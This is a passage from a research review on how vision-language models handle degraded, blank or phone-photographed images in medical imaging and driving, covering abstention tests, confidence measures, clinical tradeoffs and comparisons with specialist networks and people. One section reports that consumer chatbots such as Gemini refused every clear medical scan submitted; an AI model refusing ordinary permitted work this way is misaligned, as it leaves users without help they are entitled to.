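| Q-Insight (tuned to judge image quality) | 59.9% | 65.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 57.2% | 67.0% |
| Random guessing | 37.9% | 50.0% |

Average accuracy was 72% on undamaged images, 56% on mildly damaged ones and 67% on severely damaged ones. The errors on undamaged images also matter because some would be false alarms.

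GPT-5.4's low score on yes-or-no questions is odd, since it beat GPT-5 on the other two kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 also scored between 64% and 67%. Models from five companies are unlikely to share a weakness this closely, so the low scores may come from a difference in how the researchers ran the newer models.

In a separate task, models described the image freely and gave a verdict of good, usable or reject. GPT-5's verdicts scored 1.53 out of 2, close to the experts' 1.62, but its descriptions were less complete and less precise. A model that is asked to judge image quality may therefore decide whether to reject an image nearly as well as an expert.

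A dedicated image-quality network usually takes an image and returns a number, so it can't answer these questions. Liu, Wei and colleagues argue that such networks cope poorly with unfamiliar defects and types of scan. But because these networks read no text, mentioning a famous hospital in the prompt can't raise the scores they give. Three VLMs tuned to judge image quality in general are the nearest available comparison, and they scored only 56% to 60%, below several untuned models. Tuning on medical images works much better. *MedQ-Engine* (2026) reports 78.2% for a tuned model with 8 billion parameters, while the untuned version scored 60.1% in MedQ-Bench. The tuned model's score is close to the experts' level, but LLaVA-1.5's driving answers show that a model can recognize a defect and still ignore it when answering another question.

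### Withholding an answer

Hao and Floresca directly tested whether models withhold answers by adding an option to abstain to each multiple-choice question and telling the models to choose it if they couldn't answer with confidence. They then added noise or blur in steps until the image was completely black. Ovis and another model, LLaVA-Med, gave too few confident, correct answers on clean images to be worth tracking, so the detailed results cover only MedGemma. The middle columns of the table show the first step at which MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers fell to the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

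| MedGemma abstained on | Clean images | Noise at that step | Blur at that step | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 2.9% | 35.2% | 84.0% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Radiology, yes or no | 0.1% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 11.7% |

The damaged and black images replaced only images that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently when clean. No clinician judged when the damaged images became too poor to diagnose from, so some of MedGemma's answers at the middle levels of damage may be defensible. No diagnosis from a black image is defensible, yet MedGemma diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, for all 346 black images that replaced photos of skin lesions.

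Whether MedGemma abstained on eye photographs depended on where "abstain" appeared in the list of answers. When it was the last of six options, the model had few false alarms and abstained on every black image. When Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, MedGemma never abstained on black images. With the list reversed, it chose the same letter as before for 99.1% of the noisiest images, even though that letter now stood for a different answer. But it wasn't simply favoring one letter, because it almost never chose that letter when the option to abstain was in the middle. The reason is unclear from these tests.

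Mammography models also differ in how often they reject invalid inputs. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) offered "none of the above" as an option when asking how suspicious a mammogram looked. InternVL and Qwen chose it for 75% to 100% of invalid inputs. Lingshu chose it for an unrelated photograph but not for a blank or missing image, and MedGemma never chose it.

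Letting a model write before it decides may help it recognize unusable images. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. When the model answered directly, it abstained on 12% of them and usually diagnosed a common skin cancer on the rest. When it had to describe the image first, it abstained on 72%. Cheng and colleagues also found that free-form prompts produced more warnings. Describing the image first would be less useful if it also made the model abstain more often when the lesion was visible.

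A system could also withhold answers automatically when the model's confidence is low, but this works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 models on 18 kinds of damage and report that all of them stayed too confident as their accuracy collapsed. They asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were:

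$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of the ten answers that chose option $i$. By this measure, a model that repeats one answer regardless of the image gets a perfect confidence score.

"Collapse" is also too strong for the average model, which lost 3 percentage points. Radiologists had set the strongest damage at a level where diagnosis was difficult but still possible, so answering with unchanged confidence was sometimes reasonable. Hao and Floresca's results are more worrying. When they blurred skin images beyond the step shown in the table, 78.5% of MedGemma's wrong answers still met their standard for confidence, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have missed most of the errors.

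Some researchers train models to decline to answer, while others add a separate detector that can block the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training with blank and mismatched images reduces invented answers, but describes worse performance on valid images as an open problem. The detector in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) blocked answers about blank and unrelated images, but in one example it also blocked an answer about a relevant CT scan. Both methods target missing or wrong images, which are easier to identify than a scan that is too blurred to use.

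### Missed disease and repeat scans

Some false alarms are worth accepting if they prevent enough missed diagnoses. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can judge this tradeoff with a clinical cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of outcome.

Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 900 are usable and 100 are nondiagnostic. In each group, 20% of patients have the disease. The model detects 90% of disease cases on usable images and 50% on nondiagnostic ones. Whenever the model abstains, the clinic repeats the scan and gets a usable image.

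Without abstention, the model misses 18 of the 180 cases on usable images and 10 of the 20 on nondiagnostic ones. If every bad image were repeated, it would miss only 2 of those 20. With a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the totals are therefore

$$\text{missed} = 28 - 8D, \qquad \text{repeats} = 100D + 900F$$

| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Missed disease | Repeat scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
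| Never abstain | 0% | 0% | 28.0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 21.6 | 125 |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 20.4 | 365 |
| Always abstain | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 1,000 |

Compared with never abstaining, the moderate rule prevents 6.4 missed cases and requires about 20 repeat scans for each one. The strict rule prevents only 1.2 more, with 200 additional repeat scans for each. It makes sense only if the clinic considers a missed case worse than 200 unnecessary scans, which is unlikely for a minor condition but possible for a treatable cancer. Most of the extra scans repeat usable images that were wrongly rejected, because usable images are far more common than bad ones.

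In Cheng and colleagues' test, the average detection rate for nondiagnostic X-rays was only 11.5%. At that rate, the model would prevent about one missed case per 1,000 patients. The number of repeat scans would depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, which Cheng and colleagues don't report.

The example overstates the benefit of abstaining, because a patient who couldn't hold still for the first scan may also move during the second. The clinic would then have paid for a repeat and still have no usable image. Sending the first image to a radiologist may be better in such cases, particularly if a repeat would expose the patient to more radiation.

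## What happens when people photograph a scan and send it to a chatbot?

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a chatbot both a scan and a phone photograph of the same scan, so we don't know how much the photograph itself changes the answer. The nearest evidence is that specialist networks lost little accuracy on carefully taken photographs of chest X-rays, though one tuberculosis program raised more false alarms. Chatbots start out less accurate. On clean electrocardiograms (ECGs), none of six chatbots got more answers right than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

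### What the camera adds and the picture leaves out

The most distinctive effect of photographing a screen is *moiré*, a pattern of stripes or colored bands. It comes from interference between the display's pixel grid and the camera's sensor grid, as *Dual-Scale Condition-Shift Editing for Robust Real-World Image Demoiréing* (2026) explains. If the screen's pixels repeat every $d$ sensor pixels, with $d$ close to 1, the stripes repeat every

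$$\Lambda = \frac{d}{|d-1|}$$

sensor pixels. At $d = 1.05$ the stripes are 21 pixels apart, and at $d = 1.02$ they are 51 apart, so moving the phone slightly can more than double their width. Tilting the phone makes $d$ vary across the picture, which bends the stripes. According to *Improving Complex Moiré Removal with Generative Supervision* (2026), moiré can also destroy texture and structural detail, and on an X-ray faint texture may be the only sign of disease.

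Glare hides part of the image, tilt distorts its proportions, and careless framing cuts off the edges. The phone sets its exposure from the whole scene, so a bright light box around a film can make the lungs too dark in the photo. Messaging apps then compress the file, which removes more of the fine detail.

A photograph of a CT scan also fixes choices that a radiologist would normally keep changing. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, from about −1,000 for air to well over 1,000 for dense bone, and a screen shows only 256 gray levels. The viewing software therefore displays a *window* of densities with center $L$ and width $W$, and gives a density $x$ the gray level

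$$g = 255 \cdot \min\Bigl(1,\; \max\Bigl(0,\; \frac{x - (L - W/2)}{W}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

With a window from 15 to 100, which suits looking for bleeding in the brain, everything at 100 or above appears white, so most detail inside the skull bone disappears. A radiologist can switch to another window, but no chatbot can recover that detail from the photograph.

The photograph also shows only one slice of the scan. *Benchmarking Two Leading Large Language Models for Pulmonary Embolism Identification*, a study of blood clots in the lungs, had about 250 slices per patient. A clot may appear on only a few of them, and most patients wouldn't know which to photograph.

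### Specialist networks on photographed X-rays

*CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) is a public collection for testing how networks handle photographs of chest X-rays. A computer displayed 10,507 X-rays one after another on a monitor and triggered a Nokia phone on a tripod to photograph each one. After every few hundred images, the researchers changed conditions, for example by moving to another room, opening the blinds or switching between a matte and a glossy screen. A physician also photographed 1,000 of the X-rays with a handheld iPhone, varying the angle and distance. A smaller set contains 200 photographs of printed films on a light box.

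Phillips and colleagues also simulated photographs. Their program raised contrast and brightness by about 10% or lowered them by about 17%, added a white patch to imitate glare and curved lines to imitate moiré, and moved the corners inward by up to 5%. The changes were mild, and a physician checked that the images were still good enough for diagnosis. (They attribute moiré to a mismatch between shutter speed and screen refresh. That mismatch instead causes flicker-banding, which *Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) treats separately.) In all the photographs of monitors, the X-ray is centered and the lungs are fully visible, so the collection can't be used to test the effect of bad framing.

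Two studies tested leading networks from CheXpert, a public chest X-ray competition, without retraining them. In *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a physician had five seconds to photograph each X-ray on an ordinary monitor. The ten networks tested had an average AUC of 0.924 on the originals and 0.916 on the photographs, and none lost more than 0.01.

Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *CheXphotogenic*, tested eight networks on CheXphoto's photographs of 668 X-rays. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance:

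$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ count correct "present" and "absent" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ count false alarms and misses. Unlike AUC, this measure depends on a cutoff, so it can fall even if the ranking of patients stays the same.

| | Originals | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| *CheXpedition*, AUC | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| *CheXphotogenic*, AUC | 0.871 | 0.856 |
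| *CheXphotogenic*, MCC | 0.588 | 0.560 |

The abstract of *CheXphotogenic* mentions a drop in "several" models, but the results section reports a significant drop in all eight. The average loss in MCC is small, though the paper gives it as 0.036 in the text and 0.029 in a table. The two studies also report different results on the original X-rays, even though both used top entries from the same competition, so their AUC scores aren't directly comparable.

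Radiologists had an MCC of 0.568, close to the networks' average on photographs. Overall, five of the eight networks did not differ significantly from the radiologists, and three were worse. The networks' weakest task was detecting fluid around the lungs, where seven did worse than the radiologists. Photography doesn't fully explain this, because it significantly lowered only four networks' scores on that task. The paper gives one score for the radiologists, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose by reading photographs.

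People sometimes miss findings when they view scans on a phone. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which most participants missed a hip fracture on a smartphone even after enlarging the image.

### Printed films and tuberculosis screening

Many clinics in poorer countries still print X-rays on film. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested Genki, a tuberculosis screening program that accepts photographs of film as well as digital files. They used X-rays of 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City, 58 of whom had tuberculosis. They printed each X-ray, put the film on a light box in a darkened room and photographed it with a phone on a tripod half a meter away, keeping the uncovered part of the light box out of the frame.

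AUC was 0.94 with the digital files and 0.92 with the photographs. The difference was not statistically significant, but 58 cases may have been too few to detect a real one. Specificity was significantly lower with the photographs. The table compares specificity at matched sensitivity, so a lower figure means more false alarms. The last column shows results for ten local clinicians who read the digital images.

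| Genki's sensitivity | Digital files | Photographed films | Clinicians at similar sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.3% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| 87.9% | 90.9% | 81.6% | 66.3% |
| 91.4% | 89.3% | 81.1% | – |

At the highest sensitivity, photographs raised false alarms from about 151 to about 266 among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis. Photographs made healthy chests look slightly more abnormal to the program, raising their median score from 0.01 to 0.03. Codlin and colleagues suggest that a better cutoff could limit the extra laboratory tests, but they had already chosen the cutoffs to match sensitivity, so a stricter one would miss more cases. The program still raised fewer false alarms with photographs than the clinicians did with digital files.

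A patient's snapshot would be worse in most respects, since someone at home might hold the film up to a window, at an angle, with a lamp reflecting off it. Codlin and colleagues write that the effects of room light, tilt, low resolution and printed text over the lungs are still unclear. Genki's developer also designed it to accept photographs of scans, and it only has to give one score for one disease, while a chatbot has to recognize the kind of scan and decide what to look for.

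### What chatbots do with imperfect pictures

The closest thing to a paired test is *Diagnostic Accuracy of Two Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems Versus Dental Students*, which gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same 50 dental X-rays in full and cropped versions. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Gemini's rose from 72% to 82%, but that change was not significant.

The net figures don't show how often answers changed. The reported significance tests imply that, after cropping, ten of ChatGPT's correct answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right, a total of 11 changes. They imply that Gemini, which seemed to benefit from cropping, had 15 changes, with ten answers becoming right and five becoming wrong. Some of these changes may be random, since a chatbot can answer differently when asked the same question again. Submitting the uncropped images again would show how many.

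The evidence on ECGs comes from clean files rather than photographs. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 70 ECGs exported from hospital records as sharp images, with nine questions about each. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 78.3% of its answers correct, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 78.9%, based on the paper's counts of each finding. ChatGPT-5's balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, was 61.8%, so it got some information from the images. A small model specialized for ECGs reached 64.4%. No chatbot detected more than one of nine cases of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. These chatbots date from 2025, but ECGs were also the weakest task in *CardioBench* (2026), where the average score was 17.25 and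 the best 20.15.

A photograph could remove much of the remaining information. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) describes a program that converts paper tracings back into electrical signals. On clean paper, the true signal had about 5.4 times the power of the error for flatbed scans (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7.3 decibels) and about 1.3 times for phone photographs (1.05 decibels). The paper attributes the photographs' lower ratio to curved sheets, uneven light and motion blur. Some of the error may come from shifts in timing, which would matter less to a reader who counts the squares on the ECG paper, because the printed grid bends along with the tracing.

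A photograph of a skin or mouth lesion is the original image, so there is no cleaner file to compare it with. The photographer's skill can still affect the diagnosis. In *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, 360 patients photographed their own skin before and after brief training, and a resident doctor then took a third set. Dermatologists' diagnoses from the photographs matched the clinic's for 79% of patients before training, 84% after training and 87% with the doctor's photographs. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with chatbots, which can make more basic mistakes. In one case from *From Prompts to Practice*, surgeons placed an eyelid lesion at the outer corner of the eye, but ChatGPT placed it on the inner part of the right lower lid, Gemini on the outer part of the left lower lid, and Grok on the right upper lid.

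Studies of chatbots on CT scans usually start from hospital files and remove problems that a patient's photograph would have. For *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage from Computed Tomography Images*, researchers selected the five slices that best showed the bleeding, cropped out everything outside the brain and had radiologists check that no image was flipped or rotated. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, a technologist picked a median of three slices per patient because the interface accepted at most ten images. The scores therefore apply to cases where an expert has already found the abnormality.

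A paired test would be easy to set up because CheXphoto's validation set contains photographs of 234 X-rays whose originals are also available. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same question about the original, the photograph and a photograph of another patient's X-ray. The third image would test whether the chatbot's answers depend on the image. However, newer models may have seen these public images during training.

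### Refusals and company guidance

Some chatbots refuse to read scans. In *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) uploaded 16 X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI images to four consumer chatbots. Gemini refused all 16 and Copilot refused four, three of them ultrasound images. ChatGPT and Grok answered every time. The refusals were content-policy messages about clear images from the web, so they don't show that Gemini or Copilot can recognize a poor scan.

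They also describe products from early May 2025, including Gemini 1.5, although the paper came out in October 2026. In July and August 2025, Gemini 2.5 gave Soubh and colleagues an answer for every ECG they submitted through its public website. The policy may have changed with the new model, or it may have treated ECGs differently from scans.

Chatbots can also refuse images of some diseases more often than others. In *Accuracy of AI Tools in the Diagnosis*, a pilot study of mouth lesions, Copilot did not process many of the photographs, particularly those of cancers. That does little harm if the person then sees a dentist, but some may try another chatbot instead. Users can see when a chatbot refuses, but they may not notice a failed upload if the chatbot answers as if it had received the image.

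Users can't always tell which model has read their image. Soubh and colleagues had to drop Grok-4 from their results because Perplexity, the service they used to access it, had sent some of the questions to ChatGPT-4 without notice.

OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page for a feature that connects medical records, describes the feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" but gives no advice on photographing scans. OpenAI's older documentation for GPT-4 with vision was more specific, warning that the model was unsuitable for specialized medical images such as CT scans. Elon Musk, by contrast, encouraged people to upload medical data to Grok, and Futurism reports that users who shared X-rays and PET scans received invented diagnoses.

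### How often people upload scans

Surveys show that asking chatbots about health is common, but they don't count scans separately. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 20% use them to understand lab results. The most relevant figure is from *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll of 1,343 US adults by the health research group KFF, which found that 13% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to get explanations or advice.

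The share who had uploaded a scan is probably well below 13%, since test results and notes are often plain text. But even 1% of US adults is more than 2 million people. Among those who had asked AI about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a health professional, so in some cases nobody would catch a chatbot's mistake.

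## Do multimodal models hold up better than specialist networks and human experts?

Existing tests don't show that VLMs hold up better than people or specialist networks. People and good specialist networks often start from much higher accuracy, so they can lose more points on damaged images and still be more accurate. The best result for VLMs comes from driving, where Gemini 3 found more objects in naturally degraded frames than two specialist detectors did.

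### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison uses the same images, the same questions and the same strength of damage for everyone. It also needs clean scores well above chance, because a model that can't do the task has nothing to lose. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes":

| | Clean | Damaged | Drop | Errors on 1,000 damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
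| Model A | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 200 |
| Model B | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 450 |

Model B's accuracy doesn't drop on damaged images, but it makes more than twice as many errors on them as model A. Model B still looks more robust after correcting for chance, because model A lost a third of its 45-point advantage over guessing and model B lost none of its 5-point advantage. Model A becomes the worse choice only if its accuracy on damaged images falls below 55%. A comparison should therefore report the score on damaged images as well as the drop.

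BEVFormer and DETR3D are specialist networks that detect objects in three dimensions. Averaged over six corruptions, DETR3D kept 71% of its clean score and BEVFormer kept 59%, and Xie and colleagues describe DETR3D as the more robust. But the two scored almost the same on corrupted frames, 30.8 for DETR3D and 30.6 for BEVFormer. DETR3D kept a larger share because its clean score was lower, at 43.4 compared with 51.7.

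### People and models on DriveBench

On clean frames, people answered 93.3% of DriveBench's multiple-choice perception questions correctly, while the best model answered 60.0% correctly. Corruption removed most of that lead. Xie and colleagues' scores for people under 15 corruptions average 60.9%, compared with 56.7% for GPT-4o and 58.8% for Phi-3.5. People did better than GPT-4o under eight of the corruptions and worse under the other seven.

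The human trial was very small, with each score based on 15 of the 200 scenes. A score of 93.3% therefore means 14 correct answers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. The average over all the corruptions has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is more than the gap between people and GPT-4o. The researchers tried to use different scenes for each corruption, so some of the variation between corruptions may come from the scenes. They kept participants anonymous, collected no demographic data and don't report how many people took part or whether they could drive.

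In fog, GPT-4o scored 61.0% and people scored 33.3%. But GPT-4o also scored 59.5% on black frames, so its score in fog may not depend on the image. Guessing evenly gets about 33%, while always answering "going ahead" gets 50% on the full question set.

The judge scores understate how well people did. Xie and colleagues report that people's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3 for perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 for behavior. Half of the perception points are for the explanation, but people only chose an option because writing explanations would have taken too long. Even a perfect participant could therefore score at most 50, less than the 52.5 that InternVL2 scored on black frames.

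The published judge scores for people also have some inconsistencies. The detailed perception scores under corruption average 32.4, not 38.3, and the lower figure fits their accuracy better. The behavior score of 69.5 is the same as people's accuracy on that task, so it probably isn't a judge score at all. Fifteen right-or-wrong answers also couldn't produce an accuracy of 69.5%, since 10 correct would be 66.7% and 11 would be 73.3%, so the behavior trial must have used more answers or given partial credit.

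Newer models come closer to human performance on intact images. GPT-5.5 scored within about 8 points of people on MVDriveBench, but the researchers didn't test how well people did when views were missing.

### Radiologists and an image-only network

The reader study by Lotfinia and colleagues is a better comparison, because radiologists and models answered the same questions about the same chest X-rays. Two board-certified radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. The one with eight years of experience scored 86.0% and the one with ten years scored 82.0%, while the eight models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

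The models that use the image did worst on X-rays without the finding, answering "yes" for 40% to 49% of them. Their specificity was 14 to 35 points below the radiologists'. Part of the gap may come from image size, because the radiologists saw X-rays 512 pixels wide and the models received versions 224 pixels wide. The answer key is also imperfect, since it came partly from software that reads radiology reports. The two radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the cases.

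The balance matters because a model can score well on an unbalanced set without using the images. In a second set of 80 cases, the finding was always present. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, and a language model that received no X-rays scored 83.8%. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%.

The radiologists also read X-rays with a black rectangle over the region that another radiologist had marked as evidence. The table shows how many of their correct "present" answers changed, compared with those of the three VLMs that use the image:

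| Covered area | Radiologist, 8 years | Radiologist, 10 years | VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked region, all cases | 38.4% | 13.3% | 20.5% to 27.7% |
| Marked region, where the box was accurate | 62.2% | 24.4% | 18.9% to 35.9% |
| Corner of the image | 4.7% | 0% | 4.8% to 5.5% |

A stable answer is a good sign only if the image still contains enough evidence for it. Answering "no" after the evidence disappears is reasonable, so these changes shouldn't count as a loss of robustness. If they did, the more accurate radiologist would look the least robust. The radiologists had instructions to judge from the rest of the image, and they evidently differed in how much they inferred from it.

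The specialist network in this study, RAD-DINO, combines an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding. It outperformed every VLM on the questions it could answer, and its balanced accuracy was at least 3.2 points higher where the answer depended on the X-ray.

RAD-DINO's classifiers had trained on some of the test images, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. On the 1,400 questions with a mix of present and absent findings, its balanced accuracy was 61.9% for those images and 66.9% for the others.

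Covering the marked region changed only 6.3% of RAD-DINO's correct answers, far fewer than for any VLM that uses the image. RAD-DINO may use signs of disease elsewhere in the X-ray, or clues such as tubes and wires that tend to accompany disease. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so the low figure isn't clear evidence of robustness.

The VLMs' one advantage was recognizing input that wasn't an X-ray. Given the cat photograph instead of X-rays, RAD-DINO reported the finding in 84.0% of cases, while Gemma-4 declined to answer most of the questions, usually because there was no chest in the picture. A classifier like RAD-DINO cannot decline, so a hospital would need to check its inputs separately.

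### Dedicated ECG software

A much larger gap between a specialist and general-purpose models appears in ECGs. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, gave 928 ECG images to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ECG Buddy, a program approved for medical use in South Korea. Of these images, 239 came from patients having a heart attack. The counts below follow from the published rates:

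| | Heart attacks missed | False alarms | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no heart attack" | 239 | 0 | 74.2% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 152 | 164 | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 646 | 29.6% | 51.6% |
| ECG Buddy | 8 | 20 | 97.0% | 98.9% |

Gemini missed few heart attacks because it reported one in nearly every image. Both chatbots did this badly even though the researchers had picked, for each one, the cutoff that best separated the two groups. Two clinicians who reviewed some of the explanations judged more than half of those from each chatbot to be completely wrong.

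At least one author is affiliated with ARPI, the company that makes ECG Buddy, so an independent repeat would be useful. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the images are public and the gap is very large. But not every specialized model does this well. In the six-chatbot ECG test described earlier, which asked a wider range of questions, a small specialized model's balanced accuracy was only 2.6 points higher than ChatGPT-5's.

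The study used ordinary images, so it doesn't measure robustness, but its results show why comparing drops in accuracy on blurred or creased ECGs could be misleading. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy works out at 56.3%, so image damage could lower it by only about 6 points before it reached chance. ECG Buddy could lose 40 points and still be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o is on clean images.

### Specialist detectors and VLMs on the same frames

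Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison for driving in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*. They tested ten VLMs and two specialist detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4, on PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 difficult road scenes. Each VLM had to list the objects in a frame and give the position and size of a box around each one. To help, the researchers drew a border around the frame and rulers along its top and left edges.

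The best model depended on the kind of damage. In naturally degraded frames, with real rain, snow or glare, Gemini 3 had the highest recall. It also had the highest average precision, which rewards finding objects without adding false ones, when predicted boxes needed an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true ones. In frames with artificial damage, YOLOv5 had the highest average precision at that threshold and RT-DETRv4 had the highest recall. Over the whole collection, RT-DETRv4 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 (0.420 to 0.407) when average precision included stricter overlap thresholds, up to 0.95.

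Zhou and colleagues conclude that VLMs are better at recognizing what is in a scene and specialists at locating it precisely. Part of the specialists' advantage in locating objects may come from the answer format. The prompt asked for coordinates to two decimal places, which means steps of 8 pixels in a frame 800 pixels wide. For a car 40 pixels wide, rounding alone can move the box by 4 pixels and reduce the overlap to about 0.82, enough to fail the strictest thresholds. The prompt also didn't ask for confidence scores, which researchers normally use to rank a detector's boxes when they calculate average precision.

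The study doesn't compare each damaged frame with a clean copy, so it shows which model does best in bad conditions, not whose performance drops least. The natural and artificial frames also show different scenes, so the type of damage may not explain the change in ranking. PeSOTIF's scenes were chosen because they were likely to cause perception failures, and if they were chosen with conventional detectors in mind, the selection would favor the VLMs.

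DriveBench includes clean copies of its images, but it tested detectors and VLMs on different tasks. The table compares them on the six corruption types that both tests include. The first two rows show detection scores out of 100, and the other rows show accuracy on perception questions.

| | Clean | Brightness | Darkness | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Fewer colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
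| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 41.7 | 25.3 | 40.6 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 36.4 |
| DETR3D | 43.4 | 41.8 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 17.2 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 60.5% | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| People | 93.3% | 80.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 46.7% |

GPT-4o looks far more robust than the detectors, but its task was much easier to do without seeing the image. It was given the object's position and three possible answers, so it could still guess when the image was blank. A detector had to find every object and estimate its location, size and speed, so it could report almost nothing from a blank image.

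### Does broad pre-training make VLMs more robust?

VLMs might hold up better than networks trained on one task because they learn from huge and varied collections of images, so fog, blur and bad lighting differ less from their training data. Xie and colleagues trace this idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text and has proved unusually robust to images unlike those it was trained on. They say that whether this robustness extends to driving VLMs has not been studied enough.

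The evidence is stronger for image encoders than for complete VLMs. *Boosting Single-domain Generalized Object Detection via Vision-Language Knowledge Interaction* (2025) describes a detector that uses what a model like CLIP has learned from images and text. On artificially corrupted street scenes, it ranked first or second across the settings tested, compared with detectors trained on images alone. This suggests that broad pre-training can help, although the detector's new training method may account for some of the gain. The detector is still a specialist network that outputs boxes rather than answers in words.

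A VLM passes the encoder's output to a language model, which may not use it. Gemini 3's results on natural damage are the best evidence that a complete VLM can benefit from broad pre-training. But Gemini 3 was the only one of the ten VLMs that matched RT-DETRv4 across all of PeSOTIF's degraded frames. The other nine also had broad pre-training, so broad pre-training isn't enough by itself.

Specialist networks also vary in how well they hold up. Their performance fell sharply when camera views were missing but very little on carefully taken phone photographs of X-rays. They can also be pre-trained on broad data. RAD-DINO's encoder was trained without labels on about 590,000 chest X-rays, which are narrow compared with internet data but varied for its task.

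Comparing a VLM with a specialist therefore changes the training data, the model size and the way the model answers at once. A cleaner experiment would attach a simple classifier and a language model to the same encoder, then test both on the same clean and corrupted images, and with no image. If both lost accuracy at the same rate, the encoder would probably be the weak point. If the classifier stayed accurate and the language model didn't, better images or a more robust encoder would help little.

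## How far do these test results carry over to systems in use?

The results carry over best to systems that rely on a model's answer with few other checks, such as a chatbot reading a patient's scan. They apply less to a car like Waymo's, which also has lidar, radar and a separate check on each planned path. But safeguards can also fail. US regulators are investigating nine crashes of Tesla cars in glare, fog or dust, and have initially found that the software failed to detect poor visibility or warned the driver too late.

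### What is in cars and hospitals

Waymo's driverless taxis use a VLM to supplement other networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that identifies objects from combined camera, lidar and radar data, and a VLM, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets camera images of unusual situations. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the VLM can signal that the car should take another route. A third network uses the output of both to plan a path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. A VLM that misjudges whether a vehicle is turning, as many did in DriveBench, would therefore do less harm in a Waymo taxi than in a car that relied on the VLM alone.

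NVIDIA gives the model a larger role. Its DRIVE AV software runs a conventional perception and planning system alongside an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into a driving path. The product page places the Alpamayo vision-language-action model in the end-to-end part, but NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models" that developers use to train smaller ones for the car. Both descriptions could be true if the smaller models share the name.

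NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter version meant to run in the car. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path, during which a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels between 2 and 3 meters. The tests of Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 therefore cover related models, not necessarily the software that customers drive with.

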